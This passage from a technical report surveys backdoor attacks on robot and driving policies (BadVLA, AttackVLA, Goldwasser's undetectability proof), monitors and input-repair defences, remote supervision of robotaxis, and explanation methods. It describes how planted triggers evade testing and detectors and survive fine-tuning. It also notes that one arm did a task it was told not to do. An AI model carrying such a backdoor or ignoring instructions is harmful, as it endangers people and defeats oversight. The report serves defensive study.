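| Shadow only | Score 0.5, drives on | Score −0.5, drives on |
| Empty road | Score 0, drives on | Score −1, drives on |

A tester who tries every combination of pedestrian and shadow, but never the mark, sees only correct behaviour. Someone inspecting a network this small would notice the extra weight and ask what it was for. A large network has no such single weight, because training spreads the condition over many weights that are also used for other things.

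No programmer has to write the condition in. If someone adds tampered examples to the recordings used for behaviour cloning, the training program minimises the sum of two averages:

average of ℓ(π_θ(s), a) over the ordinary examples + average of ℓ(π_θ(s′), a′) over the tampered ones

Here *s′* is a situation that contains the trigger and *a′* is the action the attacker wants. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of attacks on vision-language-action models, describes this as learning the original task and the backdoor task jointly. The first average keeps ordinary behaviour close to the expert's. The second ties the attacker's action to the trigger, and a large network has enough capacity to do both. The network that braked whenever the dashboard light was on learned its rule in the same way, although nobody had arranged the data to teach it.

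Testing with ordinary scenes gives almost no protection against a backdoor. The 3/n rule holds only for situations like the ones in the test, and an attacker chooses which situation triggers the backdoor. In the simplest construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, an ordinary input triggers it with probability 2⁻ᵏ, where the attacker picks *k*. With k = 100, a billion random tests would have less than one chance in 10²¹ of triggering it. The triggers in the robot experiments below are much cruder, and a tester could in principle find one by luck.

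### Where a backdoor could enter

Few robot makers record all their own data and train every network from scratch. They can buy demonstrations, download a published model, or pay another firm to adapt a model to their robot, and a backdoor could enter at each of these points. *BadVLA* (2025), which introduced the first backdoor method built for vision-language-action models, assumes an attacker who controls the training but never touches the robot. The paper describes this as realistic because developers with small budgets rent training from outside platforms and many start from the same public weights. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) raises concerns about fine-tuning services that accept outside data. It also warns that a backdoor can stay inactive during the checks a buyer makes before fine-tuning and appear only afterwards.

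Tampering in purchased training data leaves the most evidence, because the tampered examples are still in the set. They show a robot doing something its instruction did not ask for, so a person who watched the right recording could spot one. A buyer who downloads trained weights has no such recordings to check.

Retraining the model on the buyer's own data may not remove the backdoor. *BadVLA* claims that its backdoors survive fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a network, at about the same size and with one more layer, so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged. A buyer would probably notice this, since such a network could not learn the buyer's task.

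### Backdoors in robot arms

*BadVLA* planted backdoors in OpenVLA and tested them in simulation on the four LIBERO task sets, with three different triggers. Without the trigger, the tampered models completed 93% to 100% of their tasks, and the untampered ones 95% to 98%. A buyer comparing those scores would have no reason for suspicion. With the trigger in view, the tampered models completed no tasks in ten of the twelve combinations of task set and trigger, and 5% in the other two. The untampered models still completed at least 93% with the same objects in view, so the objects alone did not cause the failures. A second model, SpatialVLA, gave a similar result on three simpler tasks, with 70% success without the trigger and none with it.

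Li, Zhao and colleagues ran this and other attacks on three models (OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast), again on the four LIBERO sets. *BadVLA* made the robot fail in an average of 98% to 100% of simulated trials, depending on the model. Showing misleading patterns to untampered models worked less reliably. The pattern method they later tried on a real arm caused failure in 100% of simulated trials on OpenVLA, 55% on SpatialVLA and 25% on π0-fast.

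These figures for disruption may overstate the trigger's effect, because the paper counts every failed task as a successful attack. In the same experiments, one backdoored SpatialVLA completed only 19% of the long tasks when no trigger was present, so a trigger that had no effect on that model would have scored 81%. The paper acknowledges this problem. *BadVLA* uses a stricter formula, which compares the tampered model with an untampered one both with and without the trigger, and still reports averages of 96% to 98% on OpenVLA.

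Making a robot fail is much easier than making it do something specific. Li, Zhao and colleagues also built a backdoor meant to make the arm carry out a sequence of movements chosen by the attacker, and counted a trial as a success only if the arm reproduced that sequence.

| Model | Object tasks | Spatial tasks | Goal tasks | Long tasks | Average | Normal tasks completed without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
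| OpenVLA | 100% | 90% | 92% | 19% | 75% | 88% |
| SpatialVLA | 88% | 53% | 44% | 21% | 52% | 61% |
| π0-fast | 57% | 82% | 10% | 44% | 48% | 76% |

The overall average is 58.4%, but for the long tasks alone it is 28%. The paper attributes the lower figure to the long tasks' variety and small number of demonstrations, which left too few tampered examples to cover them. The model's skill also seems to matter, since SpatialVLA normally completed only about a fifth of the long tasks and carried out the attacker's long sequences about as rarely. If so, better policies will also be better at executing a planted sequence. Skill can't be the whole explanation, though, because π0-fast completed 74% of the goal tasks normally and only 10% of the attacker's versions.

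The same team then ran 200 trials on a real seven-jointed arm controlled by π0-fast. The arm's ordinary job was to put a blue cup on a plate, and the planted sequences made it handle a piece of fried chicken instead. The targeted backdoor succeeded in 50% of trials. With no trigger present, the tampered arm did its ordinary job 60% of the time. A backdoor that freezes the arm worked in only 20% of trials, compared with more than 90% in simulation on the same model. A printed pattern shown to an untampered model made the arm fail in 42.5% of trials, but if that arm failed about as often without the pattern as the tampered one did without its trigger, the pattern did not cause most of those failures. The targeted backdoor's 50% success rate is harder to attribute to ordinary errors, since an arm told to move a cup is unlikely to complete an attacker's sequence by accident.

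Simple harmful movements carry over to real machines more easily. Li, Fu and colleagues planted backdoors that made real robots perform one hazardous movement, such as striking the table, in 90% to 97% of trials. These figures are not directly comparable with those in *AttackVLA*, because the movement was shorter and the tampering heavier.

### Driving models

There is much less evidence about cars. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) says that planting backdoors in driving agents is largely unexplored. It argues that these agents are vulnerable because a vision-language model handles sensor data and control in one shared internal space, whereas a modular system keeps the risks separate.

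Modular design doesn't make a car immune to tampering. The detector in such a car is usually a neural network too, and someone could tamper with it, although engineers could still see from the logs which stage had failed. Attack success rates from tabletop robot arms can't be applied to a moving car, because the car sees any object at changing distances and angles, and for a much shorter time.

### What the undetectability theorem proves

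Whether an expert with unlimited patience could find a backdoor by studying the network is partly a mathematical question. Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability as follows. An honest training run produces a network *h*, and a dishonest one produces *h̃* along with a secret key. A detector *A* is any program that receives a network and answers 1 or 0. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every detector that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time,

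|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| is negligible

"Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one over any power of *n*, a number that sets the level of security, so a detector of this kind does essentially no better than random guessing.

The paper proves two main results, each under an assumption from cryptography.

If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse), every training procedure has a backdoor that no efficient detector can find by feeding the network inputs and watching the outputs. The proof uses digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The tampered network treats part of its input as a signed message. If the signature is valid, the network gives the output the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves like the original. Nobody without the key can produce a valid signature, so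 nobody else can find even one input on which the two networks differ. Someone who opens the network might still find the part that checks signatures, because the construction does not hide it.

The other result covers detectors with access to everything, including all the weights and the training data. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve, as does much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. The result holds for one method of training networks with a single hidden layer, which sets that layer's weights at random, keeps them fixed, and trains only the output. The attacker uses the prescribed method and data and tampers only with the random numbers. The paper gives a similar construction for another single-layer network, under a different assumption.

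The paper proves that some backdoors are undetectable, not that all are, so its conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions would be too strong for robots. Its result for fully visible networks does not extend to the deep networks in cars and robot arms, where training adjusts all the layers after the random start. The paper calls its construction a proof of concept and leaves open whether the backdoor would survive such training. The guarantee of undetectability also requires the attacker to run the training. It does not cover someone who can only add bad examples to a data set, and the paper describes that kind of tampering as probably detectable.

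A robot's camera also makes the attack harder, because the signature must arrive with every digit intact, and changes in light and angle alter the digits. The paper says error-correcting codes would make the construction less fragile, but the work is theoretical and does not test this with a camera.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, further narrows where the theorem applies when an attacker works only through the labels of training examples, which for a robot are the recorded actions. If the attacker's examples teach a network to tell triggered inputs from ordinary ones, the training program has learned the trigger condition from those examples. Anyone else with as many examples, correctly marked as triggered or not, could run the same program and learn it too. If the attacker's network misses 5% of triggered inputs and misfires on 1% of ordinary ones,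 the copy is wrong on at most 5% of inputs. A condition too hard for anyone to learn is therefore also too hard to plant in this way. Kaneko's experiments with four language models agree with the argument, but they did not involve robots.

This result is of limited help to a robot's owner, who must first obtain triggered examples. As Kaneko says, it is about reconstructing the trigger condition of a known backdoor, and detecting whether a backdoor exists is a separate problem. It also does not cover attackers who set the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, as in the 2022 constructions.

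### Catching the trigger while the robot works

Once the trigger appears in front of the camera, a defender can work on the input that contains it, which a pre-delivery inspector does not have. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a way to neutralise a backdoor without finding it, by adding random noise to the input and averaging the results. Their proof requires the trigger to change the input by less than the noise does, but an object on a table changes the image a great deal. When Li, Zhao and colleagues added noise to OpenVLA's images, their targeted backdoor succeeded 75.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% before. Putting a protective sentence in front of every instruction reduced the attack's success rate to zero, but it did the same to the robot's success rate at normal tasks.

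*TMT* (2026) describes a detector that monitors the policy's internal values. Its developers first record runs of the suspect policy without a trigger. One part of the detector learns what the values entering the network normally look like, and another learns to predict how the values change from one layer to the next. The detector raises an alarm if the current values are too unusual or the prediction is too far off. The defender doesn't have to know the trigger or have a clean copy of the policy.

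The researchers tested the detector in simulation against three attacks on OpenVLA-OFT. They trained it on three tasks and tested it on others, then repeated the test with normal runs from all the tasks included in the training data.

| Effect of the backdoor | Caught, new tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Caught, known tasks | False alarms, known tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot fails at its task (*BadVLA*) | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 1.6% |
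| Robot pursues another goal (GoBA) | 83.4% | 8.6% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| Gripper opens (DropVLA) | 73.6% | 0% | 100% | 1.3% |

On unfamiliar tasks, a robot that picks up the wrong object is harder to catch than one that moves erratically, because each of its movements looks normal. The 8.6% false-alarm rate for the wrong-object attack would also be a burden in daily use. If a robot did 1,000 jobs a day and a trigger appeared in one of them, the operator would get about 86 false alarms a day and, on most days, one real alarm. For the gripper attack, the alarm came an average of 5.7 policy decisions after the trigger, by which time the robot may already have dropped what it was holding.

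The results on new tasks also depend on an earlier incident, because the detector chooses which pair of layers to watch only after it has flagged and confirmed one triggered run on a familiar task. The part of the detector that needs no such incident caught all the *BadVLA* runs on new tasks, but only 15% of the gripper runs and 0.6% of the wrong-goal runs. A fleet operator would therefore have much weaker protection against the first attack than the table suggests.

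*TMT* tested one attack, the wrong-goal one, on a real robot arm. When told to put a carrot in a pot, the tampered arm grabbed a knife. The detector caught every triggered run on two new tasks, with 30 runs per task, and gave no false alarms. By the 3/n rule, 60 normal runs without a false alarm are still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 5%. An older anomaly detector called RND did equally well on the arm, although in simulation it had caught only 0.6% of the same kind of attack and raised false alarms in 37% of normal runs. The physical test was probably easier than the simulated one. *TMT* also describes its simulated comparisons as post hoc, so some choices may have been made after the results were known.

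### Erasing the trigger from the image

Li, Fu and colleagues instead alter the policy's input images, using a method called Bera. They found that in the deeper layers of a tampered network, attention (how heavily the network weights each part of the image) shifts from the object the robot should handle to the trigger. Bera looks for image patches that differ from those in successful normal runs and also receive unusual attention. It blanks them out, fills the gaps using the surrounding picture and passes the repaired image to the same policy, which needs no retraining.

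The main tests all ran on real robots, with two models, four tasks and 30 trials per combination. Bera cut the attack's success rate from 90–97% to 3–13%. The strongest earlier defence left it at 43–63% on OpenVLA. On normal scenes, Bera added at most one failure per 30 trials. The samples are small, so one successful attack in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%.

Stopping the attack did not always let the robot complete its task. On one model, DexGraspVLA, the robot completed the task in 74% of triggered trials and the attack still succeeded in about 8%. In the rest, roughly one in six, the robot neither completed the task nor did what the attacker wanted. Bera was also less effective when the trigger was an object that suited the scene, which a careful attacker would presumably choose.

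The paper gives no false-alarm rate because Bera repairs images without raising an alarm. The equivalent mistake would be erasing a real object. Bera might erase an unusual object that matters, such as a child's toy on the worktop, because it looks abnormal, and success rates on four grasping and handshaking tasks don't measure how often that would happen. The robot's owner may also never learn that the policy has a backdoor unless the robot keeps a record of what Bera removed.

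An owner who learns of the tampering and can reproduce the trigger has a good chance of repairing the policy. *TMT* ran tampered policies on matched scenes with and without the trigger and retrained them to act the same way in both. Success with the trigger present rose from near zero to between 92% and 96%, and success on normal scenes changed by at most about two percentage points. These results come from simulation, and *TMT* calls them preliminary.

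### Would anyone recognise a backdoor in a working fleet?

Researchers planted every robot backdoor described above in their own copies of the models. The success rates of these attacks show what an attacker could do, but they don't show whether any commercial fleet has a backdoor.

Tampering would be difficult to confirm after an accident. An investigator with the recordings and the weights could rerun the network on the same scene with a suspicious object edited out. If the network then responded correctly, the object probably caused the error. But an untampered network can learn an equally strange rule from a coincidence in its training data, as the network in the brake light example did, and the weights would not show whether anyone had intended it. Proving tampering would require evidence from outside the network, such as altered recordings in a purchased data set or the training records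 of the firm that did the fine-tuning.

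## What human supervisors can and cannot see

When a fault or a backdoor gets past testing, a person may still notice it on the road in time to stop it. Makers give this job to safety drivers, who can take the wheel at once, and to remote operators, sometimes on another continent, who mostly answer questions the car sends. Both can see what the car does but not why, so it is hard for them to judge what it will do next.

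### How long a safety driver has

A safety driver sees the road and, in many test cars, a screen. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) used a car from the robotaxi company Motional. Its screen showed a map, the objects the perception system had detected, and the planned path in green. The driver drove by hand between tests, switched on self-driving at the start of each test, and took over if the car did something unsafe.

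The pedestrian who steps out 18 metres ahead in the first section's example shows how little time that can leave. The car, travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, has 8 metres to spare, and it covers them in 0.8 seconds. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake by itself has only those 0.8 seconds to notice that it hasn't and press the pedal. If this takes 1.5 seconds, the car has 3 metres left, and it hits the pedestrian at

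√(10² − 2 × 5 × 3) ≈ 8.4 metres per second

or about 30 km/h. Braking harder, at 8 metres per second squared, lowers this only to about 26 km/h.

To let the car drive, the driver has to predict what it will do. Braking at the first sight of any pedestrian avoids this, but then the maker never finds out whether the system would have coped. Researchers call the driver's idea of how the car makes decisions a *mental model*. A driver whose mental model includes "this car stops for cyclists" will wait a little longer before braking for one.

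Supervision also gets harder as the car drives better. If a system needs help once every 10,000 miles and averages 25 miles per hour, the safety driver watches for 400 hours, or ten working weeks, between interventions. Studies of radar watchkeeping in the 1940s showed that people looking for rare signals miss more of them as time passes. The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had been looking at a phone. Halving the number of faults doubles the wait between them and gives the driver even less practice at taking over.

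### What reaches a remote operator

Much of the public information about remote operators in the United States comes from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on seven companies' answers to questions he sent in February 2026. The report argues for federal rules, so its commentary is partisan, but its operating figures come from the companies.

When a car cannot proceed, or its software cannot determine how to, it sends a request to a remote operator. The operator replies with guidance or an approval, and the driving software decides what to do with the reply. Operators generally don't steer, brake or accelerate, but Tesla's can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. At Waymo, only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance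 workers in US robotaxi operations*.

Under this arrangement, operators mostly hear about situations that the software has already marked as difficult. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian sends no request for help with that pedestrian. A car with a backdoor would also be unlikely to send one when the trigger appears, because the attacker has trained it to respond with a definite action.

Operators can't make up for this by watching every car. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or about 43 cars each. Their workload depends on how often the cars ask for help, which all seven companies that Senator Markey asked refused to disclose. If each request took one minute (an invented figure), 70 agents could answer 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 per car, as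 long as the requests arrived evenly. But if the traffic lights failed across a district and 300 cars asked for help at once, the last 20 would wait four minutes for an agent.

The network also adds a delay. The companies gave Markey's office these one-way delays, in milliseconds. A dash means the report gives no number.

| Company | Average delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
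| Waymo, US operators | 150 | – |
| Waymo, overseas operators | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 from car to operator, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | not disclosed | not disclosed |

Research cited in the report suggests that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. At Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour, a car covers about 1.3 metres in that time. According to the report, no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote advice. A quarter of a second probably matters little when the car is standing still and waiting for an answer. The operator needs longer than that to read the question and look at the picture, and the street may change in the meantime.

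### A wrong answer in Austin

Every company assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous or outdated advice, but an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 casts doubt on this. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent its remote operators the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt.

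Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection delivered an old picture. A missing licence is unlikely to explain the mistake, since the agent was in Michigan and the report's complaint about licences concerns Waymo's overseas staff. Six vehicles in all passed the bus, one of them while the Waymo car was waiting for the agent's answer, so a direct view of the bus did not prevent the mistake either.

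In this case, human supervision made the outcome worse, because the car had stopped correctly and moved off only after the agent's reply. The agent only answered a question about the bus, and the software chose the manoeuvre. The published account does not establish why the agent answered "No" or how the software weighed that answer against its own camera images. The incident is therefore evidence that the combined system failed, but not that a learned component was faulty.

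Remote help is also too slow for emergencies. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB account mentions a remote agent only after the collision, when the agent contacted 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. At 17 miles per hour, a car covers 18 metres in about 2.4 seconds, which leaves almost no time for it to send a request and for an agent to check the video and reply.

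### Why a correct stop doesn't show a correct reason

Many self-driving cars have a backup system that brakes when a collision is close. From the driver's seat, a stop by the backup can look much the same as a stop by the main driving system. A safety driver who repeatedly sees a car stop for cyclists will naturally conclude that the main system takes them into account, even if only the backup is responding to them.

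Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why more stops may not help:

new odds = old odds × P(stop | planner reacts to the cyclist) / P(stop | only the backup reacts)

Suppose the driver starts out thinking the planner is four times as likely as the backup to be responsible. If the car would stop every time in either case, seeing it stop doesn't change the odds, which are still four to one after a hundred stops. Only an observation that differs between the two cases can change them. For example, the backup might brake later or harder, or the driver might be able to see some of what the planner is doing.

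It matters whether the planner or the backup stopped the car, because the backup may not work in all the conditions the planner does. It might stop the car at 15 miles per hour but not at 35, or on a dry road but not a wet one. A driver who thinks the planner made the stops at 15 will expect the car to stop at 35 too.

### How CW-Net names what the planner responds to

Kenny and colleagues at MIT and Motional tried to give the driver such a view with CW-Net (concept-wrapper network). They posted a preprint in November 2024, and *Nature* published a later version, with different studies of human participants, in September 2026.

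The original planner receives a symbolic description of the scene, *s*, which includes the road users, the map and the route. The perception system produces this description from raw camera images, and the opaque processing comes after that.

1. A trajectory generator, G, proposes candidate paths τ₁ to τₖ.
2. A scene encoder, H, condenses the scene into a list of numbers, h.
3. Another encoder, E, combines h with each candidate path to give a further list, zᵢ.
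4. A reward layer, R, turns each zᵢ into a single score, rᵢ. The more the path resembles human driving, the higher the score.

The car takes the path with the highest score:

chosen path = τ_î, where î = argmaxᵢ rᵢ and rᵢ = R(E(h, τᵢ))

"Argmax" means the value of *i* with the highest score. The developers trained this planner on 80 hours of expert human driving. An engineer can read the scores, but the numbers in zᵢ have no labels, so they don't explain the scores.

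CW-Net replaces R with two new layers. The first, C, turns zᵢ into probabilities for named concepts, such as "close to another vehicle", "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second, R′, calculates the score from those concepts:

chosen path = τ_î, where î = argmaxᵢ r′ᵢ and r′ᵢ = R′(C(E(h, τᵢ)))

The researchers trained C on scenes with concept labels (130 million examples, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*). They trained R′ to choose the same paths as the original planner, and did not change G, H or E.

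In this design, two candidate paths with identical concept outputs always get the same score, even if they differ in other ways. The concepts on the screen are therefore a step in the calculation, while a written reasoning trace may not be.

In closed-loop simulation, the planner with CW-Net scored within 1% of the original on every measure of driving quality. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes the 1% as a comparison with top driving algorithms, but the preprint compares the same planner with and without CW-Net. Tomov, a Motional engineer and co-author of the preprint, says the planner was an earlier experimental version with notable gaps. This made it a good subject for explanations, but it also means the failures below don't describe Motional's current cars.

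### Three surprising stops

The team installed CW-Net in a real car and tested it on a closed course or private lot. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel, accompanied by a support engineer and a researcher. The screen showed the concepts as percentages.

In the first case, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the display showed a high probability for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. When the driver manually moved the car farther from them and switched self-driving back on, the probability dropped and the car set off. This fits the displayed explanation, but moving the car also changed its view of everything else.

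In the second case, the car reliably braked beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the reading for the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, with no vehicle ahead. The team removed the cone, and the car stopped at the same place again. The concept reading and the speed followed nearly the same curves as before, with distances of 1.12 and 1.6 between the curves, compared with an average of more than 200 for randomly chosen events. The cone was therefore not needed for the stop, but the repeat run did not show what the network had matched to a stopped vehicle at that spot.

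The third case involved a cyclist. The car stopped safely every time, but "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver gradually noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds, so the car also approached the cyclist more slowly. Later analysis showed that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked the input features needed to take cyclists into account. The planner had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist, and rule-based systems had overruled it and stopped the car.

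The low reading gave the driver good reason to doubt the planner and be more careful, but it took the later analysis to find out what was wrong. The reading alone could not establish that, because the preprint gives the cyclist concept a precision of 0.00 in validation, which means the classifier never detected it correctly. A classifier that poor could show less than 1% even for a planner that handled cyclists well.

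### How far the explanation is faithful

A *faithful explanation* gives the actual cause of a decision. Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the score depends only on the concepts. The formula supports this claim for the choice among candidate paths, but several other parts of the system also affect what the car does.

The part of the network that produces the concepts remains opaque. The display can show that a stop was linked to "approaching stopped vehicle", but not why the network assigned that concept to an empty stretch of road. The preprint acknowledges this limitation. An engineer trying to fix the phantom stop knows which training scenes to look at first, but still has to find out what they have in common with the cone's location.

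The generator G can also determine the outcome before any scoring. If every candidate path involves braking, the car brakes whichever path scores highest, and the concepts explain only why it brakes one way rather than another. The team left out a fourth road case because the generator, not the displayed concept, had caused the braking. After scoring, the backup can replace the chosen path, as it did with the cyclist.

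The parked-car case has weaker support than the other two because it used a variant of CW-Net in which the concepts are computed alongside the score and do not determine it. The guarantee in the formula therefore doesn't cover that case, and the evidence is the match between the concept reading and the car's movements.

The concept names can also be wrong. On held-out data, the classifier's average recall was 77%, meaning that it flagged 77% of the scenes to which a concept applied. Its average precision was 23%, meaning that only 23% of its flags were correct. A false flag can still be a faithful explanation, as with the phantom vehicle, where the planner's score did depend on the wrong concept. But false flags make the display harder to use, because a driver who sees "approaching stopped vehicle" rise can't tell from the number alone whether there is a vehicle, whether the car is about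 to brake for nothing, or whether the flag will have no effect.

R′ may also use those numbers in ways their labels don't describe. Training rewards it for reproducing the old planner's choices, not for using each concept as a person would, so an output labelled "close to cyclist" could affect the car's path even if it is never right about cyclists.

### Whether explanations improve judgement

The preprint also describes an online study that tested whether other people would draw the right conclusions. The 120 participants followed simulated versions of the three events. One group saw CW-Net's explanation and the other saw a generic one, so that both had something to read. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief.

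| Group | Mean agreement with the mistaken belief | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CW-Net explanation | 3.37 | 1.63 |
| Generic explanation | 5.46 | 0.89 |

The difference is about 1.6 standard deviations, which is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. However, in all three events the driver's belief was wrong and CW-Net's display gave evidence against it, so someone who believed whatever the display showed would have done as well as someone who weighed it carefully. To tell the two apart, a study would have to include misleading displays and test whether people reject them. Such displays would not be hard to find, given the precision of 23%.

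An explanation can also increase trust without improving judgement, particularly when it looks precise. If the display had shown "close to cyclist: 95%" because of a false flag, the driver might have approached real cyclists faster than before. The study does not show how many participants would have made that mistake.

The published version goes further, according to The Rundown's newsletter article *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*. The article describes one online study of nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another that analysed data from 99 participants and compared CW-Net's concepts with information about speed and steering. The researchers reported that the concepts helped people predict what the car would do, including during surprising events. Predicting the car's behaviour is closer to a safety driver's job than agreeing with a statement,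 and speed and steering data are a tougher comparison than a generic explanation. But a person was driving the car in the public-road recordings for the 99-person study, so those participants were not judging a planner controlling a car in traffic.

None of these online studies measured whether people took over sooner or avoided more collisions. The participants also knew they were supposed to pay attention, as did the driver on the closed course, who had two colleagues in the car and was about to begin a test. A display may be much less useful after weeks of uneventful driving. The Rundown, citing the project's own page, reports that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a commercial display would have to avoid distracting them.

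Nobody can read a list of percentages and act on it in 0.8 seconds, the time available in the pedestrian example. The display helped in the cyclist tests because the driver saw the same situation several times and could choose a lower speed before the next run. A remote operator asked about an unfamiliar street cannot practise first.

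## What explanation methods recover from driving and robot networks

CW-Net, the display in Motional's test car, works because its developers rebuilt the planner's last step around named concepts. Most networks have no such step, so engineers who want to know why a car braked or an arm missed a cup have to extract an explanation from the finished network, usually after the event. The explanation gives a supposed cause, which may be a group of pixels, an internal signal or a written reason. Engineers can test any of these by changing only the supposed cause and checking whether the action changes as predicted.

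### Heat maps of influential pixels

A heat map, or saliency map, marks the parts of an image that most influenced an output. The engineer supplies a trained network, one image and one output number, such as a brake score. For each pixel, the software calculates the gradient, which is how much the output would change if that pixel were slightly brighter, and shows the results as colours over the image.

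*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) gives the simplest case. For the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is just the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), whatever the input. In a non-linear network it depends on the input. For the braking network in the first section, with a pedestrian in flat light, the gradient is

effect of p (pedestrian) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1
effect of s (shadow) = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

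An engineer would conclude from this map that the robot ignores shadows. On the empty road with a shadow, h2 is switched off and both effects are 0.5. The map of this scene shows that the shadow matters, but the engineer can make it only with a picture of the situation in which the robot fails. It also gives the absent pedestrian as much weight as the shadow, because a gradient measures how sensitive the output is to something, whether or not it is there.

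Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, either throughout the network or one layer at a time. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explained the trained network should change. They also tested networks trained on random labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed. The others gave very similar maps whether or not the network had been properly trained, as a method that mostly traces the outlines of objects would. An engineer who saw a neat outline of a pedestrian would naturally think the network had recognised one, even if it had not.

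*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the weight test to networks that draw boxes around objects, as a car's perception system does. It randomised a growing share of the weights, from none to all. One detector failed the test when the researchers used a variant of the gradient method to explain the edges of a box.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the pictures used. If a picture contains only one object, a good map and an outline look alike. When the researchers made pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, both methods they discuss passed, the plain gradient and a variant called guided backpropagation. This weakens the case against particular methods, although the researchers concede that nobody knows what the correct map looks like.

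Passing that test shows only that a heat map depends on the network's weights. To find out whether the highlighted pixels caused the action, researchers have to cover them and run the robot again. Grant and colleagues ran a similar test, without a heat map, on ACT, a small policy that controls a robot arm and takes no instructions. In simulation, masking one square of a grid over the workspace cut ACT's success rate from 100% to 10% on a cube-transfer task and from 78% to 20% on an insertion task. That part of the image evidently mattered, though a blank patch could also disrupt a policy just by being unfamiliar. The heat-map studies above used still images, so they do not show that a map can predict what a moving robot will do.

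### How a sparse autoencoder separates internal signals

A heat map shows which part of a picture influenced the network's output, but not what the network detected there. To learn that, engineers have to examine the network's internal values. Single units are hard to label because of superposition, the overlapping storage of features described in the first section. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that is trained to separate these features.

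Its input is *h*, the list of values at one layer, recorded while the robot works. An encoder turns *h* into a list of feature strengths, *z*, and a decoder tries to rebuild *h* from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec
loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The term ‖h − ĥ‖² is the reconstruction error. The term λ Σ|zᵢ| is the sparsity penalty, which increases with each active feature, and λ sets its strength.

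The three colour arrows from the first section show why the penalty is needed. Suppose the decoder has learned the red, green and blue arrows, and the input is red. The code (1, 0, 0) rebuilds the input perfectly. So does (2, 1, 1), because the three arrows add up to zero and the extra amounts cancel. The penalty is 1λ for the first code and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first, which contains only red.

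The output is a list of unnamed active features. A person or another model has to name each one by checking what the robot was doing when that feature was active.

An autoencoder can rebuild the values almost exactly and still lose information the robot needs. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues trained autoencoders that keep only the strongest features, about 64 at a time, instead of using a penalty to limit them. They then ran each policy on the rebuilt values. At one layer of OpenVLA, the autoencoder captured 99.9% of the variation in the original values, yet the arm's success rate fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA encodes each movement as seven choices among 256 steps, so a slight error can select the wrong step, and the errors accumulate. The newer policy π0.5 outputs continuous movements, and its success rate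 stayed above 95%.

### Steering robot arms from the inside

A network can also contain information that has little effect on what the robot does. Grant and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the late layers of five vision-language-action models. It identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy, even though the arms often behaved much the same whatever the instruction was. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs. Finding an instruction signal therefore doesn't show that the robot follows instructions. To test that, researchers have to change the signal and check whether the arm behaves differently.

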